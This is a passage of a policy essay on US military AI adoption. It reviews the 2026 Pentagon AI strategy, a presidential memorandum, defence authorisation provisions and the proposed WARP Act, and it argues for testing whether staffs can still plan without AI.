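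Recent policy has concentrated on speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, but leaves guidance on how to do this for later. A staff that practised one day a month would have about one practice day before the next model could arrive. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set in law. If the Army made an unaided test a condition for releasing new software, that condition might also count as a barrier, so it would be safer in an act of Congress.

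In June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which repeats the demand for deployment within a month. One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that the AI itself should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum does not specify which office is responsible for assurance or direct any money to it.

Congress has come closer to addressing the problem, though its defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year mostly encourages or regulates AI. The act directs the armed services to try AI in vehicle maintenance, as Lawfare notes, and bans systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI explains that section 1535 also creates a steering committee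 on the future of AI. Before the act passed, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee's work would include studying how advanced AI might affect commanders and their oversight of operations.

A more specific proposal is the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, or WARP Act, which Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in June. It would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills of its personnel, starting by August 2027. Researchers would have to measure performance before people use AI, while they use it and after they lose it, and record how long recovery takes. They would also identify the jobs most at risk, with particular attention to skills that are hard to recover. Their findings would help anyone trying to draw Reid's line.

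The bill would produce much of the evidence that is now missing, but on a tight schedule. If it became law at the end of 2026, the first report would be due by the end of 2027, possibly only five months after the work began, and the long-term findings two years after that. Researchers might struggle to find staff officers who have not yet used AI, so some of the "before" measurements may come too late. The final reports must recommend changes to training, but the bill does not require any unit to train without AI in the meantime.

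The Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026) says the June version of the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year included key parts of the WARP Act, among them the assessment of skills, and parts of another Kelly bill that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text on 8 December, and provisions often change or disappear in such negotiations. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee had sections on deploying AI models rapidly and on updating the policy for "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems". The policy update could bring decision-support software under the Pentagon's rules, depending on its final wording.

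Britain and NATO have published principles for military AI. Britain's, from 2022, cover human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. NATO's cover lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and bias. Delaporte says NATO's main condition is that the systems be trustworthy. None of these headings concerns people's ability to work once the system is off, and the principles alone don't require militaries to maintain it. Britain's handbook on challenging assumptions is only guidance. More detailed British or NATO training rules might cover this ability.

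The US Army could require every brigade staff to carry out one of its essential planning tasks without AI each quarter and report the result next to its usual training rating. Commanders might still rate their own staffs generously, but a missing result would show that a staff had not tried the task.
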